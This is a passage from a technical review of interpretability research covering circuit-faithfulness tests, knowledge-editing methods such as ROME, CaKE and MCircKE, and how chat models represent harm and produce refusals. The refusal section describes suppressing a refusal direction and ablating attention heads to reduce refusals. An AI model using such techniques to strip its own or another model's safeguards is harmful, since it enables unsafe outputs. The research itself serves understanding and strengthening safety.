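Yao and colleagues searched for knowledge circuits using ACDC with zero ablation. When they tested the first edges, nearly all the components still had normal inputs, but by the time they tested the last ones, the network had little in common with the original. An edge might therefore survive because it compensates for the missing signals, even if it contributes little to recall in a normal run.

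This makes both high and low scores harder to interpret. The circuit for the colours inside fruit may have scored low because it lacks general signals that its edges need, even if those edges are the right ones. The official-languages circuit may have scored higher than the full model because its components behave differently with altered inputs, not because the search removed noise.

Miller and colleagues still recommend zero ablation for studying how a model determines what kind of answer to give. Using it both to find a circuit and to test it is riskier. Retesting the same edges with mean ablation and resampling would show how much of a knowledge circuit's performance depends on zero ablation, without requiring a new search.

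### Benchmarks

A benchmark at least ensures that everyone runs the same test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, provide four tasks with fixed replacement prompts and a private test set. They measure faithfulness, $f$, at ten circuit sizes, which avoids rewarding a lucky choice of threshold, and combine the results in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

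Here $C_k$ is a circuit with a share $k$ of the model's edges. CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task well, while CMD measures how far circuits are from matching the model, so a lower CMD is better. If faithfulness were 1.2 over half the range and 0.8 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, a good score, but CMD would be 0.2 because the circuits never match the model.

Yao and colleagues' search suits the goal behind CPR because it drops edges that suppress the right answer. A circuit meant to explain how the model reaches its answer should do well on CMD.

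Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7 on this benchmark, while EAP-IG scores between 0.00 and 0.22 when it blends the input embeddings. But the benchmark tests circuits by resampling, which favours methods that also search that way. On the name task in GPT-2, EAP scored 0.03 with resampling and 0.29 with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected resampling to do better because it more closely resembles the test.

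They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the name task and checked whether each method ranked that circuit's edges above the others. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. Testing every edge by real patching scored only 0.28, although it had one of the best CMD scores on GPT-2. The researchers used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which may partly explain the low score. Still, a method that finds faithful circuits in one model may fail to find the true circuit in another.

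*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. Entrants improved on earlier methods by averaging scores from several methods, or by discarding edges whose effect changed sign across samples of the data. The second approach reduced CMD on GPT-2's name task from 0.03 to 0.02, but it did worse than plain EAP on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B (0.45 versus 0.09). Better search methods are useful, but they can't correct a measure that ranks circuits in the wrong order.

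None of the benchmark's circuit tasks tests factual recall alone. The closest are school science questions, which also require the model to choose between lettered answers.

### Statistical tests and random controls

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts.
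- *Independence*: after removing the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. An induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The circuits for names and Greater-Than in GPT-2 passed none. About half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the name circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. For the first two tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference.

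Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The name and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful even than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. So these circuits capture something real about the model, although they fail the strict tests.

In the necessity tests, removing the name or Greater-Than circuit by resampling did more damage than removing the whole model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. A network that mixes normal signals with signals from another prompt can evidently perform worse than one that uses the other prompt's signals throughout. A high necessity score can therefore also be partly a product of the test.

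Yao and colleagues used random circuits as a control. A useful addition would be to run the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. If the method finds an equally convincing result there, the original result is little evidence of what the model learned.

### Reporting several measures

Because each test has weaknesses, some researchers now report several together. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, checks whether a circuit contains components that earlier researchers identified by hand, whether the model needs it, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse. The toolkit by Seth and colleagues has six checks. Two measure faithfulness, one by replacing signals with resampled ones and the other by replacing them with zeros or averages. The other four test whether the search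 finds the same circuit with different data, and whether that circuit survives changes to the prompts, beats random circuits of equal size, and works on a related task.

Results for the name task in GPT-2 show why one faithfulness score isn't enough. EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP all found circuits that scored 1.00 with resampling, but under zero ablation these circuits scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22. Another method, CD-T, scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the same two tests, yet its 15 most important components were mostly MLPs and included none of the 15 heads in the published circuit.

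In Gemma 2 2B, an EAP-IG circuit for the same task scored 1.00 with resampling and 0.24 with zero ablation. The right name's lead was only 1.2 times as large as in a random circuit of the same size. Someone who saw only the first score would think the circuit fully explained the task.

These checks still don't add up to a verdict, because nobody has established how to weigh them when they disagree. But the disagreements help to identify what a circuit can and can't do. A reader can ask the following about any circuit claim:

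- Does the score hold up with more than one kind of ablation, including one that the search didn't use?
- Did the researchers test exactly the edges they selected, on prompts they hadn't used in the search?
- Does the circuit give the same answer as the full model on each prompt, including when the model is wrong?
- How do random circuits of the same size score, and how does a circuit for a related task score?
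- How much worse does the full model get without the circuit than without a similar number of other edges?
- Does a new search with different examples or wording find mostly the same components?
- If the claim is that the circuit stores a fact, did anyone change or transplant its weights?

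## Does knowing the circuit help to edit what a model knows?

Knowledge editing tries to change a fact that a model has stored without retraining the whole model. A good edit carries over to other wordings and to questions that depend on the fact, and leaves other facts alone. If a circuit shows where the fact is stored, editing the weights there should change it. But edits often also work in places where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, so a successful edit is not good evidence that the circuit located the fact correctly.

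### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changes the second matrix of one MLP. It treats this matrix, $W$, as a memory. The neuron activations at the subject's last token are a key $k$, and the MLP's output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. Moving the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris takes three steps:

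1. Average the activations at the subject's last token over 50 random openings to get the key $k_*$.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other input $x$, the output moves in the same direction, $v_* - Wk_*$, scaled by

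$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} x}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

This factor is 1 for the Space Needle and near 0 for a subject with a very different key. Another landmark with a factor of 0.3 would get 30% of the push towards Paris, so an edit can also affect similar subjects.

The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements. After editing, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one for 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects whose answers should not change, the model preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the model prefer the new answer for every edited statement, but the score for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

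ROME's edits carried over best to rewordings of a fact when they were made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects. The researchers took this as confirmation that the MLPs there store facts. But they had compared averages over many facts, and hadn't checked whether tracing a particular fact helps in choosing where to edit it.

### Tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it

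Hase and colleagues made that comparison for 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. Causal tracing placed many of them outside layers 4–9, where ROME and similar methods usually make their changes. If a strong tracing effect at layer 6 means that the fact is stored there, editing layer 6 should work better for that fact than for others. They measured the success of an edit by

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

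where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Tracing may have explained little partly because ROME nearly always succeeded. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit scores on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Results were similar when they scored edits on rewordings and similar subjects.

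This makes a successful edit weaker evidence of where a fact is stored. An edit at layer 6 doesn't show that the fact was stored there if an edit at layer 17 would have worked almost as well. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact although only some do, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Their experiments used short prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

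### Do edits replace facts or override them?

Hochman and colleagues offer a related explanation. They found that recall usually requires several layers to transform the subject's state, and they propose that an edit succeeds by changing a necessary stage of this process, wherever the fact is stored. In an experiment that supports part of this explanation, they let the model finish the layers needed for recall, then replaced the subject's state with another subject's in all later layers. This spoiled the answer in more than 94% of cases, so the rest of the model depends on the state that the earlier layers produce.

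They didn't edit any weights, so the explanation is untested. It also fits poorly with ROME's success at nearly every layer of GPT-J, since few layers are likely to be necessary if models can recall most facts by more than one route. Perhaps an edit only has to change the subject's state before attention reads from it. One could test this by editing each fact once at a layer needed to recall it and, separately, once at a layer that isn't. If both edits worked equally well, an edit would not need to target a necessary stage to succeed.

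In their 2024 study of knowledge circuits, Yao and colleagues edited GPT-2 medium to complete the prompt "Platform Controller Hub was created by" with "Intel", an answer the model had previously given almost no probability. They used ROME and FT-M, which fine-tunes a single MLP on the new answer.

Before the edit, the mover head L15H3 attended to "controller" and promoted it. After the ROME edit, the head promoted "Intel", which it had apparently picked up at the subject's position, and "Intel" became the top prediction by layer 15. FT-M worked more directly. When the researchers applied it to layer 0, that layer's MLP gave "Intel" a logit above 10, and the word immediately became the top prediction. When they edited layers 6, 12 and 18, the answer again rose sharply at the edited layer with FT-M but peaked a few layers later with ROME.

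ROME therefore seems to use the mover heads that take part in ordinary recall, whereas FT-M writes an answer that dominates the model's later computation. Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may add signals to a circuit without altering what the model has stored. The Intel example can't establish this, because the model didn't seem to have the right answer stored before the edit.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting edits, gives a more informative example because the edit replaces a fact the model knew. Before editing, the first sign of South Africa as Elon Musk's birthplace appeared among the top ten tokens at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. The model evidently processed the new fact differently from the old one. ROME chooses $v_*$ to make the new answer likely, so an early,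 strong signal isn't surprising. The signal is also consistent with the edit overriding the old fact, though this is a single example.

After either of Yao and colleagues' edits, the model also wrongly answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows server. This fact is unrelated to the edited one, but both subjects are computing products and the prompts have similar wording, so their keys may overlap. The CounterFact results suggest that ROME usually does less damage than this.

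### Why edited facts fail in two-step questions

Yao and colleagues found another failure when they edited a model to change the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China. The original model had correctly given the currency and the capital of Mugler's home country, but the edited model answered "China" to both questions. A mover head that had extracted the final answer before the edit now extracted "China".

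This may be because ROME and FT-M both optimize the edit only to make the model output the new answer, not to make it use that answer in a further step. The edit may therefore push the model to say "China" whenever a prompt mentions Mugler. By contrast, when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model named California's capital.

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studied how two-step recall fails in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. To complete "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is", a model has to work out the country, move it to the last token and then find its capital. When Llama answered such questions correctly, the researchers could decode the country at the last token in 67.8% of cases, first detecting it at layer 13 on average. When Llama knew both facts but could never combine them, they could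 decode the country there in only 17.7% of cases, first detecting it at layer 21 on average.

This timing creates a problem for methods that edit fixed layers. If someone uses ROME to change the model's stored capital of the United States, the edit may have no effect on the Mathews prompt. That prompt doesn't mention the United States, so the model may not identify the country until after the edited layer. Editing late layers can also fail, because the model may already have finished the step that the edit was meant to change.

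The results for Llama fit this prediction. After editing with ROME, Llama answered 16.7% of questions correctly when the edited fact was the first step and 7.8% when it was the second. With WISE, which edits a later layer, the figures were 49.9% and 67.4%. Here, knowing how information moves through the model did help explain which edits would fail, even though it didn't identify where the fact was stored.

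### Giving the model practice with a new fact

CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing) tries to solve the problem with better training text. To teach a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, it generates plain statements of that fact and questions that require the model to use it. In one question, three people wear red, blue and green, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. The model has to identify the person before it can recall the fact, so it must recall the fact in later layers. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must use the new fact as an intermediate step to work out which page mentions the person's country.

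CaKE then trains the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a small addition to it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The matrix $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, so the addition has a rank of at most $r$. The factor $\alpha$ scales the addition. ROME's change has rank one, but ROME calculates it from a formula instead of learning it from examples.

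The researchers tested CaKE on MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with two to four steps that depend on edited facts. On its main set, CaKE scored 57.3% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 27.6% for LoRA trained on the plain facts and 17.6% for ROME. In Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were 61.4%, 24.9% and 10.7%, respectively. The gap between CaKE and LoRA was smaller in Llama 3 70B, where CaKE scored 65.4% and LoRA 53.2%. On a set of facts that had changed over time, Llama 3 70B scored 94.6% with CaKE and 90.6% with LoRA.

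Yao, Fang and colleagues drew on the circuit analysis to write the training questions, but not to choose which weights to change. They say they trained the MLPs in every layer because the best layer was hard to determine. They also didn't compare CaKE with training on multi-step questions written without knowledge of the circuit. The gains show that practice in using a new fact helps, but it is less clear whether anyone needs to know the circuit to write good practice questions.

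### Changing only the weights in a circuit

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, use the circuit to choose which weights to edit. Their method, MCircKE, joins the original facts into a multi-step question, such as who is head of state in the country where Fernando Santos is a citizen, and pairs it with the same question about Lionel Messi. It then finds the highest-scoring edges with EAP-IG and applies LoRA only to the components those edges connect. The circuits have 4,000 edges in GPT-2 Large and 10,000 in GPT-2 XL.

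They also tried MCircKE with CaKE's training questions, which helps separate the effect of the circuit from the effect of the data. The table gives accuracy on MQuAKE in per cent.

| Training text | Weights changed | GPT-2 Large, multi-step | GPT-2 Large, edited fact | GPT-2 XL, multi-step | GPT-2 XL, edited fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact only | Whole model (LoRA) | 24.1 | 48.9 | 25.6 | 52.9 |
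| CaKE's questions | MLPs in every layer (CaKE) | 35.0 | 71.7 | 40.5 | 76.7 |
| Edited fact only | Circuit (MCircKE) | 50.4 | 64.9 | 49.0 | 73.9 |
| CaKE's questions | Circuit (MCircKE) | 47.3 | 73.2 | 49.4 | 77.4 |

When the edited fact was the only training text, restricting the changes to a circuit roughly doubled accuracy on multi-step questions. Adding CaKE's questions to the training text made little difference to that accuracy, though it improved recall of the edited fact. So better training text can't explain most of the gain in these two models. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because CaKE and MCircKE also use different LoRA settings. In the larger GPT-J, MCircKE beat CaKE on multi-step questions by only three points, 59.3% to 56.3%.

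The baseline scores also vary widely between studies. On the same version of MQuAKE, Zhao and colleagues report 35.4% for CaKE and 39.0% for ROME in Qwen2.5 7B. Yao, Fang and colleagues had reported 63.1% for CaKE and 8.8% for ROME in the instruction-tuned version of that model. The tuning or the prompts may explain the difference, but MCircKE's score of 46.2% is hard to interpret when the ranking of the two older methods reverses between studies.

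MCircKE also builds the circuit from the same chain of facts that the test questions use, so the choice of weights reflects what the model will have to do with the new fact. Someone correcting a fact usually wouldn't have this advantage. A fairer test would build the circuit from one question, such as one about the head of state, and test with a different one, such as one about the currency.

Zhao and colleagues ran a further comparison on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large:

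| Part of the model changed | Edited fact | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| Everything | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| MLPs only | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| Random edges, same number as the circuit | 26.4 | 15.1 |

Training only the MLPs worked almost as well as training the whole model on questions about the edited fact itself, but much less well on multi-step questions. This suggests that the attention heads also have to change for a model to use a new fact.

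Training the components touched by random edges did far worse than training everything, which is puzzling. A set of 4,000 edges has 8,000 ends, and GPT-2 Large has only 756 heads and MLPs, so a random set should touch nearly all of them. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A clearer control would be to train a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs as the circuit.

### Side effects

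Both circuit-based methods seem to do little harm to general ability. CaKE changed Llama 3 8B's scores on four benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge by less than one percentage point each, whereas ROME lowered one of those scores by 6.5 points. MCircKE changed scores by 0.10 points on MMLU and 0.24 points on a test of common sense.

These benchmarks are unlikely to detect the kind of spillover that Yao and colleagues found with "Windows server". An edit could make a model name the wrong maker for many similar products without affecting its mathematical ability. Detecting that would require questions about similar subjects, like those in CounterFact. Zhao and colleagues also tested only one edit at a time, and acknowledge that many edits through the same heads might interfere with each other.

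### Can one circuit serve for many edits?

Finding a circuit for every edit takes a lot of computation, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether circuits for different questions resemble each other. They built 200 circuits in GPT-2 Large, each with 3,000 edges, and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the components of each of the 19,900 pairs. The overlap was substantially higher than for random sets of the same sizes. They suggest storing a few typical circuits and using them as starting points for later edits, though they haven't tried this.

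If a circuit could be reused for different facts, the method would need less computation, but there would be less reason to think that each circuit locates a particular fact. As with the circuits for different tasks that Li and Subramani compared, the overlap may mostly reflect components that the model uses for many tasks. A comparison with random sets can't rule this out.

Researchers could test whether MCircKE's gains depend on using a fact's own circuit. They could edit a fact about Fernando Santos using the circuit for an unrelated question, and compare the result with an edit that uses the fact's own circuit. If both edits worked equally well, the gains would come from training a generally useful part of the model. If the fact's own circuit worked much better, that would be good evidence that the circuit contains something specific to the fact, although the weights that store the fact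 could still be elsewhere.

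## Which parts of a model recognise harm and produce refusal?

Chat models refuse some requests, such as one to write a defamatory article about a politician. Researchers have studied refusal with many of the tools they use for facts, but it is harder to analyse. The prompt "The official language of France is" has one right answer, so a researcher can measure recall by the probability of a single token. A refusal can begin with "I'm sorry", "I can't" or "As an AI", and it may go on for several sentences. Refusal also has many triggers. A model may refuse requests about both fraud and weapons, even though they have little vocabulary in common.

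Refusal also comes largely from *post-training*. In this stage, developers use example conversations and feedback on the model's answers to turn a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, into an *instruct model*. An account of refusal therefore has to explain how a model detects a harmful request, how that detection leads to a refusal, and how much of this the base model could already do.

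Good comparison prompts are also harder to find. The France and Italy prompts differ by one word, but harmful and harmless requests usually also differ in topic and style. A component that responds to topic or style can therefore look like a harm detector.

### One refusal direction or several?

The best-known result about refusal is that a single direction in the residual stream seems to control it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a *refusal direction* by taking the difference between the average residual stream activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Suppressing the signal along this direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B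 replied that yoga could be dangerous when asked for its benefits.

Arditi and colleagues checked each answer for typical refusal phrases and used a separate model to judge whether it was harmful. Checking for phrases alone could mistake a nonsensical answer for compliance, because it contains no refusal phrases.

The effect works both ways and in many models, which is strong evidence that refusal depends on this direction. But other directions might have similar effects. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They looked for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ such that every mixture

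$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

also affects refusal, apart from the one where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. These mixtures form a *cone*. The researchers found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the directions in the cone had weak effects, especially in smaller models. Larger models may have room for more such directions, because their residual streams are wider. The vector at each position has 5,120 numbers in Qwen2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version.

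A cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Two perpendicular directions can each lie at 45 degrees to a third. If refusal depended only on the third, suppressing either of the others would halve its signal, which might be enough to change the answer. Even directions with no such overlap can affect each other, because a later layer may detect a signal along one direction and write along another. For example, Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing a direction perpendicular to the original refusal direction also weakened the original signal in later layers.

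They therefore set a stricter standard. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are *representationally independent* if suppressing $\mu$ leaves the strength of $\lambda$ unchanged in every layer,

$$\cos\left(x^{(l)}, \lambda\right) = \cos\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } \mu}, \lambda\right) \quad \text{for every layer } l,$$

and the same holds with the two directions exchanged. The cosine measures how closely the residual stream $x^{(l)}$ points along the direction. Several directions came close to this standard and still affected refusal. Each new one had less effect than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B, suppressing several together had more effect than suppressing one. That is better evidence of partly separate mechanisms than the cones are.

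The search may still have found directions the model seldom uses. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that changing a prompt's text can also weaken one of the independent directions. They acknowledge that they trained all the directions to produce the same target responses, so the search may have missed other mechanisms.

The original direction also seems to encode more than refusal. Suppressing it in Gemma 2 2B lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. Suppressing a direction found by the new search lowered the score only to 51.4.

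### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Models mostly refuse harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones could represent the harm, the refusal or both. Researchers often used the refusal direction to measure harmfulness too. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that one signal can be present without the other.

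A chat model receives the user's request inside a template, which adds a few marker tokens between the request and the reply. According to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), researchers who compared token positions found the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the marker tokens that follow it.

To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request was harmful, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". A model that judged the request harmful therefore had to answer with a word that normally begins a helpful reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that strengthening the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing that judgement.

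Because the test offers a fixed choice of answers, "No" could mean that the model judges the request harmless or that it is refusing to answer. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers said that without the fixed choice, models with a stronger refusal signal sometimes declined to answer and sometimes still gave an answer like "No".

Measurements at the end of the instruction can also be affected by its last token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) took harm readings at this position in models from 75 training runs, and in 71 of the runs the readings depended largely on that token. If most harmless examples end with a full stop and most harmful ones don't, part of a "harm direction" may only record punctuation. The steering results are less exposed to this problem, because there is no obvious reason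 why a punctuation signal would make a model judge a harmless request harmful.

Later work generally supports the distinction between recognising harm and refusing. Ifebi and colleagues found that harm can still be detected in a model's activations even when the model doesn't refuse. *HARC* (2026) describes a way to strengthen safety training by linking the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely.

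### Attention detects harm and MLPs promote refusal

These directions give little information about which components produce the signals. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured the contributions of attention and MLPs in 18 pairs of base and instruct models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

To measure *harmfulness recognition*, the researchers trained a linear probe on the output of each attention layer and each MLP. They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. To measure *refusal writing*, they used the logit lens to compare words typical of refusals, $R$, with words typical of compliance, $C$:

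$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $z_t(h)$ is the logit-lens score of token $t$ for the residual stream $h$. The amount a component writes is the change in this score when its output is added to the stream. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the average change for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a gap. An MLP that raises the score by an average of 3 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones has a gap of 2. Without this subtraction, a component that makes refusal words more likely on every prompt would seem to respond to harm.

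In all 36 models, probes separated harmful from harmless prompts better using attention outputs than MLP outputs, with the biggest difference in the early layers. Adding early attention outputs to the residual stream also made the two groups easier to separate there. MLP outputs also contained information about harm, but adding them made little difference or slightly reduced the separation. The residual stream that the MLPs read from may already have contained the same information.

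The architecture probably explains part of this result. In the instruct models, Weng and colleagues measured at the position just before the answer, where the token is normally part of the chat template and so is the same for every request. Information about the request can therefore reach that position only through attention. The result shows that this information arrives early, but not that attention itself detects the harm. MLPs at earlier positions may already have done part of the detection, much as they add a subject's properties to its representation before attention extracts a fact.

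MLPs, by contrast, contributed more in total than attention to writing the refusal signal in all 18 instruct models, and the largest contributions came near the end of the network.

To see whether the two steps are connected, the researchers ran models on 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They replaced the outputs of some attention layers in each harmless run with those from the matching harmful run. They then repeated this while restoring the normal outputs of selected later MLPs. The table shows how many of the 100 harmless requests each model refused with reasoning switched off.

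| Model | Normal run | Attention outputs replaced | Later MLP outputs also restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

Replacing attention outputs with those from a harmful request increased refusals in three of the four models, and most of the increase disappeared when the later MLPs behaved normally. The replacement had no such effect in Qwen3.5 9B and hardly any in the models tested with reasoning switched on.

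A stricter comparison on new prompts restored either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs in the same later layers. Restoring the MLP outputs removed 26.5% of the change in the refusal score in Llama, 79.4% in Qwen3 and 82.8% in Gemma. Restoring the attention outputs removed 19.2% of the change in Gemma but increased it in Llama and Qwen3. This is good evidence that later MLPs turn information from attention into support for refusal.

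The evidence for particular layers is weaker. Restoring a random set of later MLPs in Gemma removed 73.5% of the change towards refusal, compared with 82.3% for the selected set. Replacing the attention output in a single layer also had little effect on how much that layer's MLP contributed to refusal, so the response is probably spread over several later MLPs.

The two scores also seem to contain different information. Weng and colleagues used them to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both to a request. Across eight models, the average of three error rates was 38.1% with the recognition scores alone, 35.0% with the writing scores alone and 30.3% with both.

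### What does post-training add?

Post-training made MLPs write more strongly towards refusal words in all 18 pairs, but it didn't consistently improve how well the probes detected harm. The base models already contained the information needed to separate the two groups of prompts. MLPs in the instruct models wrote 4.2 times as strongly towards refusal words as towards comparable sets of other words, up from 1.1 times in the base models.

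The writing also seemed to move towards the end of the network. In the median base model, the last quarter of the layers contributed 23.01% of the MLPs' positive refusal writing, compared with 63.86% after post-training. But Weng and colleagues had tested the instruct models with their chat templates and the base models without them, so the prompt format may have caused some of the difference. They repeated the experiment on six pairs using exactly the same plain text for both models:

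| Model pair | Total MLP writing, base → instruct | Share in last quarter, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

Post-training seems to make MLPs promote refusal more strongly, since their total writing toward refusal rose in every pair. The late-layer share rose in only two pairs, and the shift to later layers depends on the model and the prompt format.

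The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of the last layers, because it can miss information in earlier ones. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo et al., 2026) found the most effective refusal direction in the middle layers of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Perhaps the middle layers build a general refusal signal and the late MLPs convert it into particular words, which would reconcile these findings.

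Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that post-training also changes how the model represents harm. Lindsey and colleagues found features for harmful requests in general, which are active mainly in user-assistant conversations. They combine inputs from many features for particular kinds of harmful content, which are active mainly in text like that used in pretraining. The model therefore seems to have learned about various kinds of harm first, then combined them into a general category of harmful requests during fine-tuning.

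A probe might not detect such a change, which could explain the apparent conflict with the finding that post-training doesn't improve recognition. Suppose a base model has separate features for fraud and weapons. A linear probe can add them together and separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even if the model never combines them. After post-training, the model might have a single feature that combines them, but the probe's score could stay the same.

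The general features in Haiku are often active on the line breaks between the user's request and the reply. This fits the evidence from open models that the tokens just after a request matter for refusal.

### The start of the answer

Weng and colleagues also measured refusal writing during reasoning in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, which can write out intermediate steps before answering. Probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning, though less well in the middle. The MLPs' total refusal writing remained low at the points sampled during the reasoning, then rose to a median of 16.76 just before the first word of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the figures at that same point were 13.94 for the MLPs and −1.47 for attention.

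Some of this jump comes from the choice of words. "I" and "cannot" are natural ways to begin a refusal but are less likely in the middle of a chain of reasoning, even if the refusal is already determined. The researchers tried three other word lists in two of the models and found the same timing. But those lists also consisted of words that begin answers, so the results can't rule out this explanation.

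The choice of word list also affects the comparison between attention and MLPs. Weng and colleagues tested all four lists in three models, and MLPs wrote more than attention in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the exception, a list of eight words chosen from Qwen3 8B's own answers gave 7.16 for MLPs and 7.73 for attention. Some words selected this way were very general, such as "or" and "any" among the refusal words for Qwen3 14B, and "of" and "The" among the compliance words for Llama 3.1 8B. Such words may partly measure a model's style.

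Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token. In several reasoning models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusal was high during the reasoning but fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues interpret this as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the end.

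The probe may have been detecting harm rather than refusal. Its refusal examples came from a set of harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so the two groups differed in topic as well as in whether the model refused. A high score during the reasoning might only mean that the model still represented the request as harmful. The score fell little or not at all at the end in Qwen3's reasoning models, and it rose in some better-aligned models. These results are easier to reconcile with those of Weng and colleagues.

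### A few heads or many components?

To explain the fall, Yin and colleagues gave the probe the output of one attention head at a time. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the refusal score. Ablating about 3% of the heads made poorly aligned models refuse more often and reduced harmful answers to below 10% on the test prompts. This is stronger evidence than the probe scores alone, because ablation changed the models' behaviour.

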